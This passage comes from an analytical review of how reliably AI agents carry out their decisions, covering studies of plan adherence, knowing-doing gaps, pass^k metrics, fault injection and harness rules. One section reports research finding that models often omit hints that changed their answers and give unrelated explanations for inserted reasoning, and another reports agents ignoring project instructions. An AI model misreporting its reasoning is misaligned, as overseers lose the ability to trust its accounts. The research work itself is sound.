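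It would also be misleading to compare the 12–68% for plans as text with the 100% for enforced plans. Oota and colleagues did not apply their rules to enforcing programs, because the code of these programs leaves no alternative to the declared order. But a program can keep to the order without finishing the plan. With DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench Verified, the fixed program completed about 30% of its planned steps within the allowed budget, and the whole plan in only 1% of runs. Many of these runs might have failed the rules that the text plans had to pass. Oota and colleagues argue that order and completion are different properties and that evaluators should measure both. In the same test, the hierarchical program finished its whole plan in only 0.5% of runs but fixed the most bugs.

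### Good plans on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separates three abilities of web agents: making a plan, executing its steps by clicking and typing, and revising it after a failure. To test execution alone, the researchers gave agents good plans for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the steps of each plan from experts' notes on the task's essential stages, and the researchers corrected the steps by hand.

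With these plans, GPT-5-nano achieved the user's goal in 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. GPT-5-nano completed every step in 38.5% of tasks. The plans averaged about three steps, so if every step were equally likely to fail, each would have succeeded about 73% of the time. GPT-5-nano judged all of the results, including its own, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. All three models are small and cheap and received the pages as text, so larger models that can see the screen may do much better.

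GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time. When it went directly to a web address, the address didn't exist 32% of the time. In about a tenth of failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. This repetition resembles self-conditioning, but Aghzal and colleagues did not plant errors, so the model may instead have misunderstood the page each time.

The kind of error the model made depended on how it had to express its actions. When it had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because it named a button that didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list of possible actions, only 2% were invalid, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure. The list replaced invalid actions with wrong ones, which can be worse because a harness can reject a click on a nonexistent button but will carry out a click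 on the wrong one.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck for web agents. That conclusion depends on what counts as the decision. A step such as "filter the results by price" doesn't specify which menu to open, so the model still has to choose its clicks. A wrong click is an execution error if the decision is the step, but if the decision is the click, most of these failures are bad decisions that the browser carried out correctly. The dictionary task avoids most of this ambiguity because each word calls for exactly one look-up and one addition.

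### When an agent should leave its plan

Suppose the refund agent plans to look up the order, send 60 euros and email the customer, but the look-up shows that a colleague has already refunded the order. If the agent still follows its plan, it will score perfectly on adherence, but the customer will get the refund twice.

Aghzal and colleagues found something similar on websites, where agents completed a substantially larger share of tasks when they could revise their plans once after exploring the site. The revised plans resembled the experts' plans less than the originals did, but they worked better because the agents now knew what the sites were like.

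Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested this more directly by changing the plan. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs using the SWE-agent harness. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The researchers also ran the agents without a plan and with six variations of it, such as leaving out a stage, adding one, or repeating the plan every five steps.

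The standard plan led to more fixed bugs than no plan, but a bad plan was worse than none. An agent with a bad plan would therefore have done worse by carrying it out reliably. Some additions that looked sensible also reduced success, particularly when they didn't suit the way the model already worked. Leaving out a stage hurt results even when the agent usually skipped that stage. The plan may affect how a model works even if the model doesn't follow it step by step.

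Agents generally followed the standard plan more closely in the runs that fixed the bug. This doesn't show that following the plan caused the success, because an easy bug may also make the plan easier to follow. The reminders are better evidence, since the plan stayed the same. Repeating it every five steps reduced departures from it and increased success, so at least some of the departures seem to have been lapses rather than good judgement. Others looked deliberate, and Liu and colleagues describe agents that adapted the plan to the problem's difficulty.

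The rules that Oota and colleagues applied to text plans count a run as failed whether the agent forgot a step or dropped it for a good reason. The failure rate therefore probably overstates how often agents neglect a step they still intend to take. Recording revisions to the plan would help separate these cases, although a model could invent a reason for skipping a step it had forgotten.

Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to name things or which tests to run. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 such instructions with the changes that agents had made in public projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either almost always or almost never. Random slips would have put most instructions near the average. Agents probably misread, overrode or never saw the ones they never followed.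 Those instructions may never have been part of any decision, in which case ignoring them isn't an enactment failure. Finding out would require knowing what the agent believed it was supposed to do when it acted.

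## Experiments that compare what a model knows with what it does

Researchers can find out what a model believed when it acted by reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand, asking it directly, or training a probe to predict a fact from the network's internal activations. They can also compare the model's results with those of a reference player, a program that gets the same information and uses it well. If the reference player does much better, the information was good enough and the model used it poorly.

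A model has a knowing-doing gap, also called a belief-action gap, when it holds a correct belief and acts against it. This differs from low enactment reliability, which means often failing to carry out a chosen action, as when someone intends to exercise but stays at home. A model can know every relevant fact, draw the wrong conclusion and carry out that conclusion perfectly. It may also work out the facts without settling on any action.

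### Untried buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, on a bandit task. The model chose among buttons that each gave a random reward around a fixed average unknown to the model. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. To do well, it had to press the buttons that had given the best rewards so far while also trying others that might give more.

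The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm is a standard solution. It scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often, then presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating any. The researchers told the model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them.

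A rationale counted as correct if the button the model calculated to have the highest score really did have it. By this test, 87% of the rationales were correct (an appendix gives 89%). But after a correct rationale, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The harness pressed a random button when it couldn't find a valid answer, so some of the remaining presses may not have been the model's choice.

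If the calculation counts as the decision, enactment reliability was only about 21%. But a sample answer in the paper suggests a different interpretation. The model scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and the untried buttons at infinity, which it said it would explore later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, contradicting its own arithmetic, and pressed green. If the decision is the last choice an outsider can read, the model made a bad decision but enacted it correctly. One example can't show how common this was, but it makes 21% a doubtful estimate of enactment reliability.

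A press that was both greedy and optimal counted as optimal, and the two are always the same once a player has tried every button. Every press in the greedy category therefore happened while at least one button was still untried. To get the rationale right in those cases, the model only had to recognise that an untried button scores infinity. The failure looks more like a bias against exploring than a general inability to act on a calculation. This is supported by another experiment, in which Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB algorithm when Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start.

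The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the models' own reasoning. Training reduced the reward that both models lost through bad choices, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they compared rationales with actions only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train. The trained models might have learned to calculate better, to follow their calculations more closely, or just to press new buttons.

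### Knowing when to use a tool

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* looked for knowledge in the activations of four small open models. Whether a model needs a calculator depends on how good it is at arithmetic, so the researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. The models then answered 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and 817 factual questions with a search tool. Their tool use did not match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

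Some models called tools too often and others too rarely. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of problems and failed to call it when necessary on 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%.

The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the activations just before the model answered, whether a tool was necessary. In most mismatches in the two models they traced in detail, the probe's prediction was right and the model's action was wrong. Many mismatches occurred even when the probe was confident. The researchers conclude that the models usually recognise the need for a tool but fail to call one.

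To reduce these mismatches, the researchers forced a tool call when the probe predicted that a tool was necessary and blocked calls otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement on factual questions was smaller, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama.

The Qwen3-8B result on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the model needed the calculator on only about 14.5% of the problems. Taking the calculator away would have reduced its mismatches to about that rate without any probe. Many of its original mismatches were also harmless, since an unnecessary calculator call only wastes a little time. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it needed the calculator on about 41% of problems, so neither always calling it nor never calling it would have come close to the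 probe's 14.8% mismatch rate. Llama's activations clearly contained useful information about when it would fail.

*From Knowing to Acting* describes a simpler approach, in which researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks in two ways. In one run, the model could not act and had to name the tools that the task required. In the other, it did the task with tools available. The published gap is the share of tasks on which the model named the right tools but used the wrong ones, minus the share on which it named the wrong tools but used the right ones.

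On tasks that strictly require tools, this gap was 42.6 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the reasoning version. The table gives the percentage of these tasks, and of tasks that require no tools, that fall into each category.

| | Tools required, standard | Tools required, reasoning | No tools required, standard | No tools required, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
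| Named right, used right | 53.2 | 92.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Named right, used wrong | 43.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 19.9 |
| Named wrong, used right | 1.3 | 2.4 | 38.9 | 13.6 |
| Named wrong, used wrong | 1.6 | 1.2 | 53.0 | 61.8 |

These figures come closer to an enactment rate if we count only the tasks where the model correctly identified which tools, if any, it needed. When tools were required, the standard version used the right ones 55% of the time and the reasoning version 96%. When none were required, the standard version made no calls 78% of the time (on only 32 tasks) and the reasoning version 19%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model make the calls it had identified as necessary, but not avoid those it had identified as unnecessary.

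The standard version named the right tools on 97% of the tasks that required them, but this figure may overstate its knowledge, because it also said it needed tools on 92% of the tasks that required none. A model that always says it needs tools will look knowledgeable on tasks that require them, so part of the 42.6-point gap may come from a habit of saying yes when asked about tools. Reasoning does not always close the gap, since DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points on the tasks that required tools. On tasks that mixed steps that required tools with steps that didn't, GPT-5.5 named the right tools but used the wrong ones 57% of the time.

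### What the gap costs

The percentage of mismatches between what a model knows and what it does is a poor measure of how much they matter, because a missed tool call can ruin a task while an unnecessary one does little harm. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) measured the cost of mismatches in dollars. Their agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions can go wrong, such as congestion at the port or trouble at a supplier, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them, such as how long ships are waiting. Each week it places an order and writes down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

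The reference player receives the same weekly reports as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the order that is cheapest on average. Some earlier benchmarks used a reference that could see the hidden facts, so an agent might have fallen short only because it knew less. Deb and Krishnan also ran a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. The agent's score is:

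skill = (cost of simple rule - cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule - cost of reference)

In one game, total costs were $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the reference and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562/2,169, or about 0.26.

In their written reasons, four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems over fifty games each, usually in the week the problem began. Their costs differed far more. Average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, -0.13 for Grok 4.5 and -0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last two scored worse than a rule that ignores the problems. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main difficulty is getting from a correct stated belief to the costly action it calls for.

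The models both underreacted and overreacted to disruptions. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the port was congested but counted the goods stuck behind the congestion as available stock. It ordered nothing more and had empty shelves for four weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by flying in goods, fixing its freight rate for four weeks and ordering 80 units, although it already had 117 on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

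The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the reference uses the true probability that each problem will start, continue or end, whereas the models get only a description in words. A model could recognize that the port is congested and have no good way of estimating how long the congestion will last. The detection score also has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would get a perfect score. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems fastest, which fits with overreaction but might also mean that they named problems too freely.

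Deb and Krishnan also report how often the agent ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. This ranged from 24% for Grok 4.5 to 34% for Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Sonnet 5 missed a problem, it ran out less often, in 19% of weeks. Deb and Krishnan point out that severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves. The stockouts that followed a correct diagnosis therefore aren't necessarily failures to act.

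Neither of the two examples above is an enactment failure. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that another order would only add to an oversized pipeline, and it ordered nothing, as it had decided. The losses that *STOCKTAKE* measures come mostly from bad decisions made after good diagnoses.

### Beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) combined probes with a calculation of what a good player would do. Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played a repeated two-choice game, a version of poker and a word game in which one player has a hidden identity. The researchers trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and asked the models about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five comparisons.

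The researchers then worked out the best action given each probe's reading. Suppose action A yields 10 if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while action B always yields 4. If the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, then A has an expected payoff of 7, and a model that picks B gives up 3 on average. Sobotka and colleagues found that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

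They also tried to change what the models believed. Pushing the activations towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on actions. Writing the belief into the prompt had a stronger effect, but neither method consistently raised payoffs. Putting the belief in the prompt should have helped if the models had merely failed to retrieve it, so the harder part seems to be working out which action a belief favours. In the repeated game, the prompt asked for only a single letter, so the models couldn't write out a calculation. They also tended to favour particular letters.

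When researchers read a model's belief early in its reasoning, the final action may differ only because the belief changed later, as often happened in the grid-world puzzle of Okcu and colleagues.

### From reasoning to conclusion

These studies mostly compare what a model knows with what it does, but Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, also examines the conclusion the model states in between. In the experiments, language models play Texas Hold'em poker. At each turn, a player can compare its equity (roughly, its chance of winning the pot) with the pot odds (the amount it must add to stay in, as a share of the pot after adding it). Wang's reference rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

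In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimate of both numbers, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines, followed by the action in machine-readable form. It made 791 decisions, of which 60.6% matched the reference. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, 65% came from misapplying a correctly stated rule to plausible numbers, 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity, and 16% were borderline. Misapplied rules therefore account for at most about 26% of all the model's decisions.

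In one case, the model estimated its equity at 0.42 and correctly calculated that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" the threshold and chose to call. In 97% of the misapplications, the rule implied a raise and the model did something more cautious, whereas random arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions.

The three models tested almost always took the action they had decided on. The action contradicted the labelled decision 0.3% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek played fewer hands and its true rate could be as high as about 4%. When Wang instead inferred the decision by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rates of contradiction were 26.4%, 22.0% and 33.3%. Models often mention several possible actions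 before choosing one, and the search frequently picked the wrong one.

Wang's finding is compatible with the other evidence. In the sample answer from the button task, the model also went wrong between its calculation and its conclusion. The tool-use study appears to disagree, because it places most mismatches between recognising a need and making a call. But most of its mismatches could have occurred where Wang found most of his. The study compared a probe's reading directly with the action, without separately checking what the model concluded, so the gap it measured covers both the step from knowledge to conclusion and the step from conclusion to action.

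Wang's figures for the final step are probably close to a best case, because the labelled decision came right before the action and the model only had to repeat a word it had just written. A refund agent, by contrast, might decide on 60 euros, then read three emails and look up two orders before sending the call. The error counts also rely on a simple rule that is not optimal poker, so some of the model's caution may have been good judgement.

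Wang's further claim, that giving models the rule doesn't help them follow it, is weaker. The prompt that supplied the rule told models to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds. When equity was well above the pot odds, the scoring accepted only a raise, so a model that called could lose marks despite following the prompt. The prompt also told models not to write out their reasoning, so they had to estimate equity silently.

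### Does the gap lie in the measurement?

Wang's phrase search shows that a bad way of reading decisions can create a large gap where almost none exists. A sceptic could extend this worry to most of the other results:

1. A model fails to enact a decision only if its action differs from the decision it had reached.
2. Researchers can't observe that decision directly, so they infer it from a rationale, an answer to a question or a probe.
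3. What a model writes may not be what determined its action, and a probe may pick up information that the model never uses.
4. So a difference between the reading and the action doesn't show that the model failed to enact its decision.

The first premise follows from the definition of enactment and the second is hard to deny, so the argument depends on how often such readings are wrong. There is good evidence that readings of rationales can be wrong. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes tests that told models a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this hint changed a model's answer, three reasoning models mentioned it in their reasoning 47% to 68% of the time, and the best of the other models did so 13% of the time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that models often write out reasoning that they don't perform internally. They found a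 direction in the activations that controls how much a model relies on a written step.

Written reasoning does sometimes affect what a model does, though. Hao et al. (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasoning into models' own traces and found that it influenced their answers. When asked afterwards, the models gave unrelated explanations instead of acknowledging the inserted reasoning. This suggests that reasoning a model writes before it acts, as in the button and poker tasks, is somewhat more trustworthy than explanations it gives later.

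Asking the questions in a separate run creates a further problem, because the model carries no decision from one run to the other. *From Knowing to Acting* uses this design, and the benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) appears to as well. It pairs questions about a model's opinions or values with questions about what it would do. A mismatch between two such answers shows that the model is inconsistent, but does not necessarily mean that it failed to carry out a decision.

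A probe may also detect something other than what the model believes. The tool-use researchers trained their probe on which questions a model got wrong, rather than on what it believed. A probe trained this way could learn to predict failure on multiplication from the length of the problem, even if the model never treated length as a reason to use a calculator. The probe did worse on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible in the wording. Han and colleagues likewise found that a probe could be detecting the next word instead of a settled answer.

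To test whether the probe was doing the inference, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. These did little better than chance at predicting an opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the activations must have contained something the model had computed. They did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. This control makes it unlikely that the probe was doing all the inference, but it doesn't show that the model used the result when it chose an action.

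Another reply is to change the activations and see whether the action changes. If it does, the model presumably uses the information in those activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed many decisions about tools this way. But changing activations can put a network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so the size of the effect may be little evidence of how the model normally decides.

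The payoff analysis avoids this problem because it does not change the model's activations. It compares what the model earned with what it could have earned by using the decoded information. The model had this information and could have done better with it, whether or not the information counts as a belief. *STOCKTAKE* is even stronger in one respect, because it can show that the agent paid too much without a probe or rationales, and uses the rationales only to suggest why.

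The 95% figure mixes the value of the information with the value of calculating correctly. In the paper's sample game, one action has a higher payoff than the other whatever the opponent does, so a player who can compare four numbers would always choose it without any belief about the opponent. Comparing the model with a player that calculates perfectly but has no information about the opponent would separate the two values.

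These replies seem enough to show that the gap is real, because models do leave valuable information unused. But the size of the gap doesn't measure enactment reliability, because a model that never drew the right conclusion had no right decision to carry out. Among these studies, only Wang's labelled decisions isolate the step from decision to action, and they show enactment reliability of at least 98% in conditions that made enactment easy. A more demanding experiment would have an agent record its choice in a fixed form, do a lot of other work, and state the choice again just before acting. Researchers could then distinguish changed decisions from enactment failures.

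## Repeated runs, injected faults and changes to the agent's software

Most tests of agent reliability don't record what the agent decided. Researchers run the same task several times, or run it again with a broken tool or a reworded request, and count how often the agent succeeds. These tests measure how dependable an agent is overall, but a failed run could come from either a bad choice or bad execution.

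### Eight successes in a row

The metric pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Suppose the refund agent handles a certain kind of complaint correctly 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Its pass^8 is then 0.9^8, or about 43%, and its pass@8 is 1 - 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%.

Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt counts, such as giving customers refunds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench (2024), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes the database of an airline or a shop.

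Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 and pass@8 scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. The second agent is easier to work with because its users can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

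To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times, count the successes c, and calculate the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n would all be successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed, a random draw of eight leaves out the failure 20% of the time, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, this estimate is too low, because the true pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. But the same agent will succeed in all ten runs about 35% of the time and get an estimate of 100%. Over many sets of ten runs, the estimates average 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give too high an average.

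Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks done by clicking and typing. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks and in all ten on about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of its runs, and in all three runs on 61.2% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 35% of them, so its failures were mostly concentrated on certain tasks.

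### Consistency in 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each model five times on every task. They used the 165 questions of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. They turned off the random choice of tokens where a model allowed it.

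Each model's overall reliability score was the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is how similar the outcomes, actions and costs are from run to run. Robustness is how much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the request is reworded. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety was reported separately, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

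Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p - 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the score is also 1 if all five fail, as with an agent that never manages to send a refund.

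Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure something other than capability. They argue that a company can debug or work around an agent that always fails at the same tasks, whereas random failures are much harder to manage. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a score designed this way can't be used as a measure of enactment reliability.

The score for consistent outcomes can also fall when an agent improves. If a model goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score drops from 1 to an average of about 0.2. Some of reliability's lag behind accuracy might therefore come from the scoring. Consistent outcomes make up only a ninth of the overall score, so they can't explain much of the lag alone. But robustness to faults and to format changes makes up another two ninths, and most models already scored near the maximum on both, so that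 part of the total had little room to rise. The low scores for consistent outcomes are better evidence of a problem than the flat overall trend, since even the newest models often failed at tasks they could sometimes complete.

### Faults, formats and wording

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. Rabanser and colleagues placed software between the agent and its tools to inject a fault into 20% of calls. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%. The rest included dropped connections, refusals due to too many requests, and incomplete or empty replies.

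To test format changes, the software renamed fields (for instance, "flight_number" became "flightNumber") and rewrote times in a different format (14:00 became 2:00 PM). It translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the task stayed the same. To test wording changes, a language model rewrote each request as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, fragments and typos.

Each robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. A model that is right only 20% of the time, with or without faults, scores 1.

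Most models lost little accuracy from faults or format changes, but some lost a lot from rewording, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the models handled real technical failures better than changes in phrasing. They suggest that τ-bench allows so few valid actions that a slight misreading does little harm, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to start a different search.

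The models may have coped well with faults partly because so few faults reached them. In the published pseudocode, the fault-injecting software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so at a 20% fault rate an agent would receive an error on only about 2.1% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have about a 19% chance of receiving any error, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. If the experiments used this code as printed, the high scores reflect the benefit of retrying more than the models' ability to handle faults.

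The pseudocode also leaves out a common fault in real systems, where a call times out even though the action succeeded, as when the confirmation of a refund gets lost. It never runs the call when it returns an error, so a timeout in the pseudocode always means that nothing happened.

### Why an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues separated three possible reasons for inconsistent results: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary from run to run.

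A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more likely ones. The researchers turned off this randomness for three small open models and measured the share of tasks on which each model succeeded in all three runs. The share rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others. Small differences in how the computer responded, such as a window opening slightly later, could account for this.

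They tested the other explanations on larger models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
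| Clarified, with that plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |
| Retries without specific feedback | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Retries with clarifying feedback | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

The researchers clarified instructions by rewriting them to state what the benchmark's scoring program would check. For example, "make the title bigger" might become "set the title in 24-point type." This improved GPT-5's results by about 12 percentage points. Under the original instruction, an agent that chose 20-point type and applied it would have carried out its choice perfectly, but the scoring program would have failed it. Some of what looks like unreliable execution is therefore a reasonable reading of an unclear request. The size of the effect is less certain because the rewritten instructions could also contain hints about how to do the task, though the researchers tried to leave them out.

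To study variation in plans, the researchers ran the clarified tasks several times, had a model write a plan based on the successes and failures, and gave that plan to the agent in later runs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 became more reliable, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less reliable at first and then mostly recovered. The researchers conclude that variation in plans is a key cause of unreliability.

But these plans, unlike the originals, stayed the same from run to run and contained lessons from earlier runs that the researchers had correctly labelled as successes or failures. Those lessons should help even an agent whose plan never varied. In a separate test, the three small models, with random token choice still off, wrote a plan in advance without such lessons and reused it in every run. The share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by about five points for Qwen3-VL-8B and about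 one for OpenCUA, and fell by almost four for UI-TARS-1.5. Using the same plan every time was evidently not enough, so the lessons probably account for much of the gain in the larger models.

### What repeated runs can attribute to execution

An agent that always chooses correctly but carries out only 90% of its choices has the same 90% success rate as one that carries out every choice but chooses correctly 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, both have a pass^8 of 43%, so repeated runs can't distinguish them. The violations that Rabanser and colleagues counted in τ-bench are ambiguous in the same way. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which they attribute to the difficulty of working with exact numbers, but the counts don't show whether the agent decided on the wrong amount or made a mistake in carrying out its decision.

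Changing one condition at a time gives more information, because some changes act before the agent's decision and others after it. Rewording or clarifying a request changes what the agent reads before it decides, so a change in its results most likely comes from its beliefs or decisions. When a tool times out, the agent has already issued the call, so the first failure is one of execution. The agent must then decide whether to retry, find another way or give up, so its final success rate depends on that decision as well as on the fault. A cosmetic change to a screen could cause either kind of failure, since the agent might misread the new screen or click where a button used to be.

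One way to isolate execution would be to replay the commands from a successful run through the same harness a hundred times without the model. Every failure would then come from the harness or the connected systems. This should work well for refunds, where the same command has the same meaning each time, but it would work badly for mouse clicks, because a recorded click can miss its target if a window opens in a different place. It also wouldn't detect the model's slips, such as writing 600 instead of 60.

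### Adding rules at risky moments

Researchers can also change the harness while keeping the model the same. One way is to enforce a plan with a program that controls the whole order of work. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested a much lighter change, using written rules called "runtime policies". Under these rules, the harness steps in only when an agent reaches a situation that led to failures before. It then either adds a short instruction to what the model reads or blocks a command.

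One rule covers tasks in which a server must stay running. In an early test, an agent wrote a working server, started it, confirmed that it answered, and finished. But the agent had started the server inside its own session, so the server shut down when the session ended. Under the rule, the harness detects how the agent launched the server and, when the agent tries to finish, instructs it to restart the server as a separate process and check it again with a later command.

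Another rule stops an agent from opening a damaged database before copying it, because opening it can destroy the evidence needed for the repair. The server case is an enactment failure if the agent had decided to leave the server running, but opening the database too early looks like a bad decision that the agent carried out as intended. Any improvement from these rules is therefore partly an improvement in decisions.

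Agarwal and Jain wrote the rules after studying failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. They then tested three GPT-5.6 models, each with its own set of rules, on 87 tasks with two attempts at each. The models, from least to most expensive, were Luna, Terra and Sol.

| Model | pass^2 without rules | pass^2 with rules | pass@2 without rules | pass@2 with rules | Change in cost |
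|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 72.4% | -5.2% |
| Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% | 73.6% | 80.5% | +0.9% |
| Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% | 86.2% | 87.4% | +47.7% |

With the rules, Sol passed eight more tasks on both attempts (pass^2) but only one more task at least once (pass@2). Agarwal and Jain conclude that the rules mostly make the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve. The other two models don't fit that description, because Luna's two measures rose equally and Terra's pass@2 rose by more than its pass^2.

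Chance could also produce much of Sol's pattern. Without the rules, Sol passed 19 tasks on exactly one of two attempts. With them, it passed six of these on both attempts and failed three on both. If Sol had a 50% chance of passing each of the 19 tasks on each attempt, it would pass about five on both attempts and fail about five on both, even without the rules. The researchers also ran the tests with and without the rules on different dates. The 95% interval for the improvement in Sol's average success runs from 0 to 10.9 percentage points, and the intervals for Luna and Terra include small declines.

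### A sham rule as a control

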